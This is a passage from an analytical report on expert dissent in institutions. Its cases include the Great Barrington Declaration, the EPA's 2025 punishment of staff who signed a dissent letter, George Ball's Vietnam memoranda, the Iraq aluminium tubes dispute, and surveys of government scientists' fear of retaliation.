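Bhattacharya, then a health economist at Stanford University, wrote his own declaration with Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford at a think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. It dates from 4 October 2020, two months before the first Americans were vaccinated outside trials. They argued that COVID-19 lockdowns were doing lasting harm to health and schooling, and that the virus was more than a thousand times as deadly for old people as for the young. They proposed "focused protection", under which people at low risk would live normally and build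 up immunity through infection, while society shielded the vulnerable until the virus could no longer spread easily.

Many epidemiologists thought the plan would kill large numbers of people. In the John Snow Memorandum, which *The Lancet* published that month, a group of researchers raised several objections:

- The vulnerable made up a large part of the population, and many of them lived with younger people or depended on them for care. Nobody could isolate them all while infection spread freely around them.
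- No one knew how long immunity after infection would last. If it faded, epidemics would keep returning.
- Younger people could also die or suffer long illnesses, and a surge of cases could overwhelm hospitals and delay treatment for everyone else.

Later events mostly supported the critics. Vaccines arrived within months, so a person who avoided infection that winter could often get vaccinated before being exposed to the virus. Reinfection also became common as new variants spread. The declaration's position on the harm of long school closures was better supported, and some critics also acknowledged that harm.

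On 8 October 2020, NIH director Francis Collins emailed Anthony Fauci, head of the agency's infectious disease institute, about the Great Barrington Declaration. He called its three authors "fringe epidemiologists" and wanted a "quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. Publishing a rebuttal is a normal part of scientific argument, and it doesn't stop a document from circulating or punish its authors. But Collins ran the agency that funded much of the research in the field, and scientists who needed its grants might have hesitated to side with people he considered fringe. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three, also complained that officials had pressed social media companies to restrict such views. He joined a lawsuit over this, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the restrictions.

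By 2025 Bhattacharya had Collins's old job as NIH director, and scientists were disputing his policies. He answered them more politely than Collins had answered him, but he also had more power over them. Collins could not put Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor, on leave. The Great Barrington Declaration came from people who did not work for the NIH, so it was outside criticism rather than written dissent as this report uses the term.

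### The EPA's first three days

EPA employees sent their *Declaration of Dissent* (2025) to Lee Zeldin, the agency's Administrator, and copied Congress. They wrote that the administration was disregarding scientific expertise. The full text, which the non-profit Stand Up for Science posted in *JOIN WITH US IN SUPPORTING THE EPA STAFF*, lists five concerns. The signers accused Zeldin's office of partisan messaging and of ignoring the agency's own findings on asbestos, mercury and greenhouse gases. They also objected to the end of programmes for poor and polluted communities, the break-up of the research office and what they called a culture of fear. They said they were acting in a personal capacity, on their own time and without agency resources, and offered to support Zeldin if he changed course.

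EPA officials began sorting the signatories' names within a day. *Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter* (Bogardus, 2025) reconstructs the search from emails that the news service E&E News obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Helena Wooden-Aguilar, a senior administrator, colour-coded 215 names and identified 160 current employees. When Stand Up for Science took the names offline, her colleagues recovered them from an internet archive.

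The agency's ethics office had meanwhile cleared the signers. Its director, Justina Fugh, wrote on 1 July that they were "simply exercising their first amendment rights to express their opinions". She saw no misuse of their positions because they had declared that they were acting on their own time. Wooden-Aguilar replied that managers were "standing down for now", as Bogardus (2026) reported in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*.

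The emails about this ethics advice date from 1 and 2 July, after the letter came out, so they do not support the claim in PEER's *Newly released EPA Documents Support Employees Free Speech Rights* (2026) that employees had sought the advice before signing. Fugh's advice therefore does not show what signers relied on, but it shows what managers knew before they acted. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) identified the person who asked on 1 July as an EPA regional judicial officer.

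On 2 July Nate Nichols, an EPA employment lawyer, advised senior personnel officials to take no action against the signers that could look retaliatory or have "a chilling effect" on others. He wrote that the letter was "likely protected speech" and that punishing its signers would carry "significant legal risk". *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that his email reached several political appointees that night. The next day the agency put about 145 signers on leave.

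The EPA later described the email as a staff lawyer's preliminary advice, which covered the signers in general and did not predict that the agency would lose in court. Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer whom Bogardus consulted, said the agency's leaders might not have read the email or might have received other advice. Zeldin told a House committee in April 2026 that he had acted "on the advice of counsel". Three senior Democrats on the committee asked him that July to produce the advice, as Borst (2026) reported in *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters*.

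### Counting the people the EPA punished

The agency extended the leave several times and kept most signers away for nearly two months. Managers searched their computers and email accounts and ordered them to say whether they had used government equipment to read or sign the letter. They then cleared some signers, reprimanded others, suspended many for two weeks without pay and dismissed a small group. Union representatives mostly avoided punishment because officials had removed them from the list.

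Published figures differ at every stage, partly because some people count all signers while others count only current staff who gave their names. In a letter to Zeldin, Senator Van Hollen and 21 other senators gave the highest figures for both suspensions and dismissals (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026).

| Group | Published counts | Most likely figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 215 names on the first internal list, in Bogardus; about 270 current and former staff, in the letter from the Office of Senator Van Hollen; 620 by mid-July, all anonymous, on the Stand Up for Science page | About 160 named current staff at first, and several hundred people in all |
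| Put on leave | 139 in Newsday; 144 in *The New York Times*, which SEJ (2025) quoted; 145 in an internal EPA summary | About 145 |
| Suspended without pay | Over 50, by the union's count; over 140, in the senators' letter | At least 50, probably fewer than 130 |
| Dismissed | At least 14, according to PEER; 15, by the union's count; at least 16, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats; 20, in the senators' letter | About 15 |

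The senators' figure for suspensions is doubtful. They wrote that the agency put about 140 people on leave, dismissed 20 of them and suspended the rest. That would mean about 120 suspensions, but later in the letter they referred to over 140. They also left out the people managers cleared or reprimanded. The union's estimate may be too low if the union did not hear about every case.

The House Democrats' figure for dismissals probably has a simpler problem. They cited Bogardus's October 2025 article, which reported that the agency had dismissed six probationary employees and proposed to dismiss ten others. By March 2026 the union counted nine completed removals besides the six probationers, or 15 in all. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) also put the total at around 15, but counted seven probationers.

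The timing is also slightly uncertain. Some accounts place all the dismissals in early October, but Eos reported that the agency had dismissed at least five signers by 29 August and told ten or more others that it planned to remove them.

### The EPA's reasons

On 3 July, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin accused the signers of using their official titles on a letter "riddled with misinformation". He announced a "ZERO tolerance policy" for employees who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda. The EPA also objected that the signers had denigrated its leadership.

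Months later, managers charged those they wanted to dismiss with "Conduct Unbecoming of a Federal Employee". EPA (2025) explained its reasons more fully in one employee's dismissal notice, which PEER published with the names removed. The official who made the decision wrote that the agency did not have to tolerate conduct that undermined its decisions, harmed morale or caused disharmony. The official thought the employee's job, which involved some contact with the public, required "alignment with the Agency's communication strategies". The official also criticised the employee for signing claims about danger to public health without enough data to support them. The official gave considerable weight to the employee's most recent performance rating, "Distinguished", but decided that the misconduct was too serious for a lesser penalty.

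The senators argued that managers had turned to a vague charge because their investigation produced no valid case. They may be right that the charge was an afterthought. By the definitions used here, the dismissal was suppression with little pretext, because the EPA official quoted the dissent itself and gave it as a reason. General Groves, by contrast, had looked for an Espionage Act charge to use against Szilard.

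### What the Constitution protects

The First Amendment limits how far government employers, but not private ones, can punish staff for speaking. The main test comes from the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Pickering v. Board of Education*. An Illinois school board had dismissed Marvin Pickering, a teacher, for writing to a local newspaper to criticise how the board raised and spent money. Some of his statements were false, but the Court ruled for him because he was writing about a matter of public concern, had not made the false statements knowingly or recklessly, and had not disrupted the schools. Judges now weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen against the government's interest in running an efficient service.

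The Court narrowed that protection in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote an internal memo arguing that police had used serious misstatements to obtain a search warrant. He claimed that his superiors then retaliated against him. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

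Together, these rulings give the most constitutional protection to public dissent, the kind managers tend to like least. An EPA toxicologist whose manager demotes her for writing in an assigned memorandum that a chemical limit is too weak has no First Amendment claim, but she may well have one if she makes the same point in an open letter that she signs at home.

*Garcetti* probably does not defeat the EPA signers' claims. They stated that they were writing in a personal capacity, and presumably few of them had jobs that included writing open letters to the Administrator. Adding an official title identifies the author but does not make the letter part of the author's job. Nichols also thought the subject was "unquestionably" a matter of public concern, so the remaining question is how to balance the employee's interest against the agency's.

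In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the Supreme Court reasoned that an employee's private remarks pose little danger to an agency if the employee has no confidential, policymaking or public contact role. This may explain why the EPA emphasised that the people it dismissed had "public-facing" jobs. An agency has a stronger case against a press officer who publicly contradicts its statements than against a laboratory chemist who does the same. It can also act before any disruption occurs if it reasonably predicts one.

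But the employee in the published notice replied that signing had not affected working relationships or communication with the public. The official answered with general statements about morale and discipline. The complaint about missing data is even weaker, because Pickering kept his protection even though some of his claims were false. The EPA probably disrupted its work more than the letter had, by keeping about 145 people away from their jobs for weeks.

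The signers can also argue that whistleblower law protects them wherever they reasonably believed they were revealing, for example, a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to the public. Some of the letter may qualify, since the signers warned of health risks and suggested that Zeldin's office might have broken the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees. Much of the rest, though, is an argument about priorities.

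### Appeals and lawsuits

On 3 December 2025, six dismissed EPA employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. PEER's *EPA Employees Challenge Firings for Signing Dissent Letter* (2025) lists their main arguments, which are that the EPA violated the First Amendment, retaliated against them for their perceived politics, dismissed them without cause, and punished them more harshly than others who signed the same letter. The last argument may be the easiest to prove, because the EPA only reprimanded or suspended most of the people it disciplined.

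The agency will have to prove both the misconduct and the need for such a heavy penalty. The published notice lists Nathanael Nichols, the lawyer who had warned the agency not to discipline anyone, as the EPA official who would receive a copy of any appeal.

Lawyers for dismissed staff filed further complaints with the Merit Systems Protection Board on 28 April 2026, the day Zeldin defended the discipline before Congress (Bogardus 2026, *Zeldin pressed on discipline for EPA’s critics*). The appeals were still before the board in early May, according to PEER.

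Staff who received lesser penalties had fewer options. Federal employees can generally appeal a suspension to the board only if it lasts more than 14 days, and the EPA suspensions lasted two weeks. Mehta (2026) reports in *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter* that fifteen suspended employees instead complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal workers. The senators' letter identifies the office's acting head as Jamieson Greer, who is also Trump's trade representative. Brad Moss, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, told Bogardus that signers would struggle to get a remedy because the administration had crippled both the office and the board.

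Seven other former employees sued on 30 June 2026 (SEJ, *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*, 2026). They claimed that the agency had chosen them for dismissal because they had fewer civil service protections (Wagner, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, 2026). The same day, the 22 senators asked Zeldin to reinstate everyone he had dismissed and cancel the other penalties. Their party was in the minority, so they could not force him to act.

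The EPA's largest union sued the agency in September for ending its union contract under an executive order by Trump. The union claimed that EPA leaders ended the contract partly to make it easier to discipline the signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). The order gave the leaders other reasons to end it, so the union will need evidence of what they intended.

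### Why did the agencies respond so differently?

Trump was president throughout, and the complaints overlapped heavily, so the differences must come partly from the agencies and the letters themselves. Agency heads could choose how to respond. Bhattacharya had built much of his public reputation on the right to dissent, and dismissing people for copying his own declaration would have embarrassed him. Zeldin had no such history, and the signers had accused him by name of endangering public health. He went beyond reprimands even though his own lawyer had warned him and he could easily have stopped there.

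Whether signers gave their names probably mattered as well. The EPA's critics gave theirs, some with job titles, which let officials draw up a list overnight. At the NSF, 148 of the 149 signers withheld their names, and the one who signed openly was a union leader, so managers there could have punished almost no one. Within two weeks the EPA letter had grown to 620 signers and no longer carried any names. Anonymity protected the people who joined late, but readers couldn't check how many of them were scientists or whether they knew the subjects they were writing about.

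## How can an institution accept dissent and leave its decision unchanged?

Jay Bhattacharya met his critics at the NIH in 2025 and kept the policies they had criticised. Such a meeting may be a genuine exchange that ends in disagreement, or it may be nominal absorption, which goes further than toleration because officials can cite the dissent as proof that they considered both sides. Stimson's staff, for example, cited the 1945 scientific panel as evidence that the atomic scientists had been heard.

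### Thomson's domesticated dissenters

*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) gives the best-known description of the process. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, asked what had become of the officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Senior generalists had shut out many specialists as the issue grew more sensitive, and the doubters who remained went through what he called "the domestication of dissenters". They wanted to stay in government and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so the colleagues made them feel at home. Thomson was his superior's "favorite dove", and he admitted that this had given him a considerable sense of dignity. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly greeted his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

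The White House also put its doubters to work on public relations because it thought they could best soothe critics who shared their doubts. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his time drafting replies to letters and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, without the question mark he had requested after the title.

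Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. Officials who object too often lose influence, so an official stays silent on one issue in order to be heard on a later one. The same reasoning discourages him from resigning. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau from 1963 to 1969, found from later memoirs that this silence had been widespread. His *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later* describes prominent officials who were "hawks by day and doves by night".

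Saving influence makes sense if a better occasion to use it will come. But Thomson also observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that each further decision increases that stake. An official who waits may therefore find his colleagues harder to persuade.

### George Ball's memoranda

Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state. Ball was a lawyer, not a scientist, but his case is useful because his memoranda and the minutes of the meetings about them survive. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists the four options in his first long memorandum, dated 5 October 1964: continuing the present course, taking over the war, bombing North Vietnam and working for a political settlement. Ball argued for a settlement. He sent copies to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser,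 McGeorge Bundy. In *Interview I*, Ball (1971) recalled that McNamara "treated it like a poisonous snake" and seemed horrified that anyone had put such thoughts on paper.

Thomson wrote that colleagues encouraged Ball to become the "inhouse devil's advocate", a person who argues the opposing case because someone has to. Ball rejected the description and said he had dictated the memorandum at home in the early hours because he meant every word of it. He thought the White House had promoted the label after the columnist Joseph Alsop revealed that the memorandum existed. If Ball was only playing devil's advocate, the public had no reason to think that the State Department's second-ranking official opposed the policy.

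Some evidence supports Thomson. *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* (White, 2007) cites a record of a meeting on 19 September 1964 at which Johnson asked Ball to serve as critic of his more hawkish advisers. Ball began writing soon afterwards. He may have been sincere even though Johnson had invited his criticism, and the invitation let Johnson decide what kind of dissent to receive. White notes that Johnson responded coldly when Ball recruited another official to his side in February 1965. Johnson found a single critic useful, but more of them might have divided his administration.

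Johnson read Ball's first memorandum in February 1965 and called a meeting to discuss it. According to Ball, Johnson would challenge later papers by page number without looking at them. Two or three times he took Ball's side against McNamara and Bundy, then approved the disputed step a couple of weeks later as pressure built up. Ball said he thought he had "slowed the process."

The decisive meetings took place on 21 July 1965, to discuss McNamara's proposal to send 175,000 troops to Vietnam. Ball predicted a long war that the United States would lose. In the morning he told Johnson, "I have had my day in court." Johnson insisted on hearing him again that afternoon, and asked whether withdrawal would destroy American credibility by breaking the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would be worse for the world's mightiest power to be unable to defeat guerrillas. A week later Johnson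 announced that he was sending large numbers of troops.

Ball's tactics fit the effectiveness trap quite closely. He helped draft the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of August 1964, in which Congress authorised Johnson to use force, and he did not oppose the start of sustained bombing in February 1965. He later said that objecting to the first air strike that month would have been futile. Even in his memoranda, he conceded more over time. In *Interview II*, Ball (1971) explained that he accepted whatever the president had already decided because he would otherwise have lost credibility with his colleagues. White concludes that Ball's dissent became consistent only once escalation had too much momentum to stop.

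Ball's memoranda eventually influenced some readers. Moyers, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson and Johnson's friend Clark Clifford all said the memoranda had helped turn them against the war, according to The American Conservative. In March 1968, when Johnson's outside advisers urged him to lower his aims, Ball heard Bundy tell the president that he now agreed with Ball. But the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, had just shown how far the war was from being won, and it probably persuaded more people than Ball's papers had.

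### Was it groupthink?

The psychologist Irving Janis drew on Thomson's essay in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Groupthink, as he defined it, occurs when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so badly that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. They censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group. Janis found this pattern in the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted them with the Cuban missile crisis, in which he thought President Kennedy's advisers had argued more freely. Among other remedies, he recommended that the leader hold back his own opinion and that the group assign a member to be devil's advocate.

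The evidence for groupthink, a popular explanation for bad decisions, is thin. Janis chose most of his cases because they had ended badly, and someone who knows that a decision failed can easily find signs of conformity in the meetings that produced it. Experiments have only partly supported the theory. In a 1977 study, Matie Flowers found that groups proposed more solutions when their leader encouraged discussion, but their cohesiveness made no difference. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues coded historical accounts of government decisions and similarly found that signs of groupthink were associated with faulty procedures but not with cohesiveness, which is central to Janis's theory.

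The Vietnam case has also become less convincing. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents generally knew how poor the prospects were and escalated anyway because they were determined not to lose South Vietnam. In 1998, Roderick Kramer reexamined Janis's Vietnam and Bay of Pigs cases and concluded that political calculation explained them better than a wish for harmony. Ball likewise remembered heated arguments and a president who feared attacks from the hawkish right. Johnson had heard the objection and understood it, so a better discussion might not have changed the policy.

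### The aluminium tubes

The American intelligence agencies' dispute over aluminium tubes shows what can happen to a written technical dissent. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in fast, thin-walled rotors. Enriched uranium can fuel a nuclear bomb.

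The government's leading centrifuge specialists, who worked for the Energy Department, disagreed. They accepted that Iraq could modify the tubes for centrifuges but considered them poorly suited to the purpose. The tubes were narrow, and their walls, at about 3.3 millimetres, were roughly three times as thick as those in the early centrifuge design to which the CIA compared them. Iraq had built better machines with carbon-fibre rotors before 1991. The specialists also had a good alternative explanation, which was that the tubes were for rockets. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

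The CIA replied that the tubes were too expensive and too precisely made for rockets. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the Energy Department had received a quote from an American manufacturer that was higher than the price Iraq had negotiated. Engineers outside the CIA added that inexperienced rocket builders might well copy a foreign design as exactly as they could, and so ask for tight tolerances. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA's analysts more confident.

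In October 2002 the agencies combined their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and called its pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence". The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented about the tubes, but only the bureau dissented from the main conclusion. The Energy Department still thought Iraq was rebuilding the programme, partly because of reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. Some of those reports later turned out to be based on forged documents.

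The dissent appeared in every important version of the estimate, but readers of each version learned different things about it.

| Document | What readers learned about the dispute |
|---|---|
| Key Judgments, the classified summary at the front | One sentence in parentheses gave the Energy Department's view that the tubes were probably not part of the programme. The State Department's separate dissent explained more of its reasoning. |
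| One-page President's Summary | Both departments thought conventional weapons the more likely use, according to a 2006 report by Murray Waas in *National Journal*. The State Department saw at most a limited nuclear effort. |
| Public white paper, 4 October 2002 | All experts agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. Most thought this was the purpose, while "some" thought it was probably conventional weapons. |

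The white paper did not identify the dissenting agencies, so the public could not tell that "some" included the government's own centrifuge specialists, or that the majority included agencies with no special knowledge of centrifuges. It also correctly included the dissenters among the experts who agreed that Iraq could use the tubes for enrichment, but the dispute was about whether Iraq intended to. Congress authorised the use of force the following week.

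Officials left out even more when they spoke in public. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in September 2002 that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. Secretary of State Colin Powell acknowledged the controversy at the United Nations in February 2003, but presented the centrifuge theory as the view of most American experts.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were meant for rockets. Some details did not fit this explanation neatly, since Iraq had been using cruder tubes in its rockets just before the war. The investigators thought engineers had tightened the specifications partly to look effective to a demanding superior.

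The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The committee also decided that prewar information had indicated that the tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, so the Energy Department's specialists were right on the evidence of the time. It criticised the white paper for leaving out the dissenting agencies' names, and blamed "group think" for the intelligence agencies' shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

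The presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had concentrated on whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges and had set aside evidence that the tubes were better suited to rockets. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated the explanation as a cover story. They had in effect required proof that Iraq did not have a programme, much as NASA's managers had required proof that the shuttle was unsafe. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysis, but it had no mandate to judge how policymakers used the intelligence.

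The Senate committee addressed that question in its final reports in June 2008. Its chairman, the Democrat Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had repeatedly presented contradicted or unsubstantiated intelligence as fact, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. The committee's milder finding on the nuclear claims was that intelligence estimates had generally supported officials' statements, but that officials had not conveyed the substantial disagreements among the agencies.

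A fairer account of the dissent would have left the nuclear claim without its main physical evidence. It might still not have prevented the war, because the estimate also claimed, wrongly, that Iraq had biological weapons and probably chemical ones.

### Does dissent improve a group's judgement?

Both cases raise the question of whether hearing an objection helps a group think, even if the group rejects it. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory since the 1960s. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six women and asked them to name the colour aloud. Two women in each group worked for the researchers.

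| What the two women said | "Green" answers from the other participants |
|---|---|
| "Green" for all 36 slides | 8.42% |
| "Green" for 24 slides, "blue" for 12 | 1.25% |
| No one working for the researchers was present | 0.25% |

About a third of the participants who faced the consistent pair said "green" at least once. Many who faced the pair, including some who had called every slide blue, later classed more of a set of ambiguous blue-green colours as green. Moscovici concluded that a consistent minority can change what people privately think before it changes what they say.

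Later research supports a weaker version of this idea. In 1994, Wendy Wood and colleagues combined the results of 97 studies and found that minorities had most influence when people answered privately and on questions only indirectly related to the minority's argument, and less influence on what people said in public. Robin Martin tried several times to reproduce the key experiment behind Moscovici's bolder claim, that a minority could change how people see a colour, and reported in 1998 that he had found no consistent support for it.

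Charlan Nemeth's research bears more directly on Ball. In a 2001 study, she and her colleagues asked small groups to discuss a personal injury claim. Some groups included a person who sincerely disagreed, while others included a devil's advocate assigned to disagree. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better ideas than role-played dissent did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the opinion. In a related study, a devil's advocate led people to think of more support for the view they already held. If the effect carries over to governments, Johnson may have weakened Ball's arguments by calling him a devil's advocate.

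But an assigned critic can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy generally produced better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2002 that an assigned critic slightly reduced the tendency of groups of employees and managers to look mainly for information that supported their first choice, and that real disagreement reduced it more. In another experiment, published in 2006, groups whose members began with different preferences chose the best job candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even if nobody had favoured that candidate at the start. This was apparently because disagreement made people share and discuss more of what they knew.

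Unlike histories of Vietnam and Iraq, these studies can show cause and effect. They also give leaders good reason to look for a real dissenter before appointing a devil's advocate. But the participants usually met for about an hour, had no careers at stake, had not spent years defending a position and made the decision themselves. In government, the person who hears a dissent may lack the power to act on it, while the person with that power sees only a parenthetical sentence about it. Nemeth also measured how people thought about a personal injury claim, which has no single correct answer against which to check their conclusions.

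Carsten De Dreu and Michael West surveyed Dutch work teams in 2001 and found that teams with more minority dissent were more innovative only if members took a large part in decisions. This is a correlation, and innovation is different from avoiding a mistaken war, but the finding fits the experience of Ball and the Energy Department, whose objections went to people who could set them aside.

### Telling substantive from nominal absorption

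An institution that says it took a dissent seriously should be able to show what it changed. The simplest check is to compare the last draft before the objection with the first version after it, and to ask four questions:

- Did the decision change? Johnson sent the troops. In the Starliner case, by contrast, NASA brought the capsule home empty, as the engineers' objections implied it should.
- Did the criteria change? An institution can keep a decision for now but agree on what evidence would reverse it. Johnson never accepted an outcome in which South Vietnam became communist, so Ball could win every argument about jungle warfare and still lose. The CIA continued to give too much weight to whether Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges.
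- Did the timing change? Ball believed he had delayed several steps. A delay matters if someone uses it to gather evidence or if it keeps another option open, but a pause of two weeks before the same decision is a small concession.
- Did the stated uncertainty change? The CIA was already calling the tubes "compelling evidence" before the October 2002 estimate, and the majority used the same phrase in it. The agencies printed the dissent beside their conclusion without becoming any less sure about the tubes.

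Absorption is at least partly substantive if the dissent helped cause even one real change. Dates can sometimes show that dissent did not cause a change, as they did for the Kabul evacuation flights. New vocabulary alone, such as a president's praise for his favourite critic or an AI company's talk of "pacing" its work, meets none of the four tests.

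## What does dissent cost its author, and does punishment silence others?

George Ball remained under secretary of state for more than a year after President Johnson rejected his case against the Vietnam War, while Roger Boisjoly left Thiokol after his colleagues shunned him. These cases do not show what usually happens to experts who object in writing, and several surveys only partly answer that question.

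### Penalties from mild to severe

| Penalty | Example | What the employer can say instead |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from meetings | NRC staff who felt left out of work activities after filing non-concurrences | The meeting was small, or the project had moved on |
| Reassignment | Archer Blood, moved from Dhaka to a personnel job | Staff rotate, and someone had to fill the post |
| Extra review of papers and talks | James Hansen at NASA, described below | Everyone's work goes through review |
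| Loss of clearance or access | Oppenheimer in 1954, Sakharov in 1968 | Security requires it |
| Dismissal | David Nutt; about 15 EPA employees in 2025 | Misconduct, poor performance or budget cuts |
| Exclusion from an industry | Soviet geneticists after 1948 | Each employer had its own reasons not to hire |

The milder penalties are the hardest to prove. An employer that dismisses someone normally issues a dated, signed notice that gives a reason, which a tribunal can test. A manager who stops inviting an engineer to meetings leaves no document, and she may hear of a meeting only afterwards. Managers make such choices every day without explaining them, so she has little to compare her treatment with. Even if she can prove that her manager excluded her, she must still prove that he did it because of what she wrote. Many legal remedies are also available only after a formal action such as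 a demotion. Being shut out of an industry is a severe penalty, but it is also hard to prove because it can result from many separate decisions not to hire someone.

In a December 2005 lecture, Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, called for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. He then told *The New York Times* that officials at headquarters had ordered press staff to review his lectures, papers and interview requests, and had warned of "dire consequences" if he kept making such statements. Much of this happened by telephone, so he had little on paper to support his account.

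### What government scientists say they fear

The Union of Concerned Scientists has surveyed US government scientists periodically for about two decades. Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020) analysed its 2018 survey in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, and the organisation reported the next one in *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023). In Canada, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union that represents most federal scientists, published its survey results in *The Big Chill* (2013) and *Defrosting Public Science*. The Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, surveyed US federal employees of all kinds in late 2025, after the government cancelled its own annual survey.

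| Survey | Invited | Answered | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2018, 16 agencies | 63,126 eligible | 4,211 (6.7%) | I can openly express concerns about my agency's work "without fear of retaliation" | 44% of EPA respondents disagreed |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2022, 6 agencies | 46,616 | 1,828 (3.9%) | Much the same | 63% of EPA respondents agreed |
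| PIPSC, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 (26.4%) | I could tell the public or media about a harmful decision "without fear of censure or retaliation" | 86% disagreed |
| PIPSC, 2017 | 16,377 | 3,025 (18.5%) | The same | 73% disagreed |
| Partnership for Public Service, 2025 | Open to all permanent career staff | 11,083 (no response rate) | I could report a suspected violation of law without retribution | 22.5% agreed |

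Fear of retaliation varied widely between agencies under the same president. At the EPA, 24 percent of respondents had disagreed with the statement about retaliation in an earlier survey. Goldman and colleagues date that survey to 2015, but the Union's other reports compare the EPA with 2007. At the Food and Drug Administration, disagreement fell from 36 percent in 2006 to 22 percent in 2018, and several respondents praised the commissioner, Scott Gottlieb. At the EPA, 65 percent agreed that their immediate supervisor stood behind scientists who took defensible but contentious positions, and respondents complained mainly about political appointees.

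The EPA's results had improved by 2022, though PEER emphasised the 37 percent who still did not say they could speak without fear. That figure includes people who declined to answer, so it overstates how many were afraid.

The two Canadian surveys were taken before and after November 2015, when a new government told federal scientists that they could speak to the media. The share who said they were not allowed to speak "freely and without constraints" fell from 90 to 53 percent, but the share who feared censure or retaliation for revealing a harmful decision fell only from 86 to 73 percent. One scientist complained of a director who "seems to not have gotten the memo". However, the question about fear was hypothetical, and it concerned going to the public rather than objecting to a manager. Some of those who reported this fear may have been thinking of ordinary discipline for breaking a confidentiality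 rule.

The American result from 2025 is the most dramatic. *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026) compares the 22.5 percent with 71.9 percent in the government's 2024 survey, in which staff said whether they could "disclose a suspected violation of any law, rule, or regulation without fear of reprisal" (Department of the Interior, 2024). The questions are similar, but the Partnership for Public Service warned readers not to compare the results directly, because it had no official staff lists. It also asked unions and associations to publicise the survey (Partnership for Public Service, *Frequently Asked Questions*), and their members may have been unusually unhappy. The federal workforce shrank by 9.9 percent between September 2024 and January 2026 (Eos, 2026), so many people had reason to fear for their jobs whether or not they spoke up. The gap of 49 points is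 probably too large for differences in method to explain entirely, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much fear increased.

### What happened to people who reported wrongdoing

These surveys mostly asked people what they expected to happen. The Merit Systems Protection Board, where the dismissed EPA employees appealed, also surveys federal employees and has asked those who reported wrongdoing what happened afterwards. About 42,000 employees answered its 2010 survey, a response rate of roughly 58 percent. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the board found that about one third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or acts of reprisal, about the same proportion as in 1992.

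This is the best estimate available, because the board surveyed a broad sample of staff and a majority replied, but it depends on respondents' own judgement of why managers treated them badly. The question also concerned reports of waste and illegality, which may threaten managers more than disagreement with a policy does.

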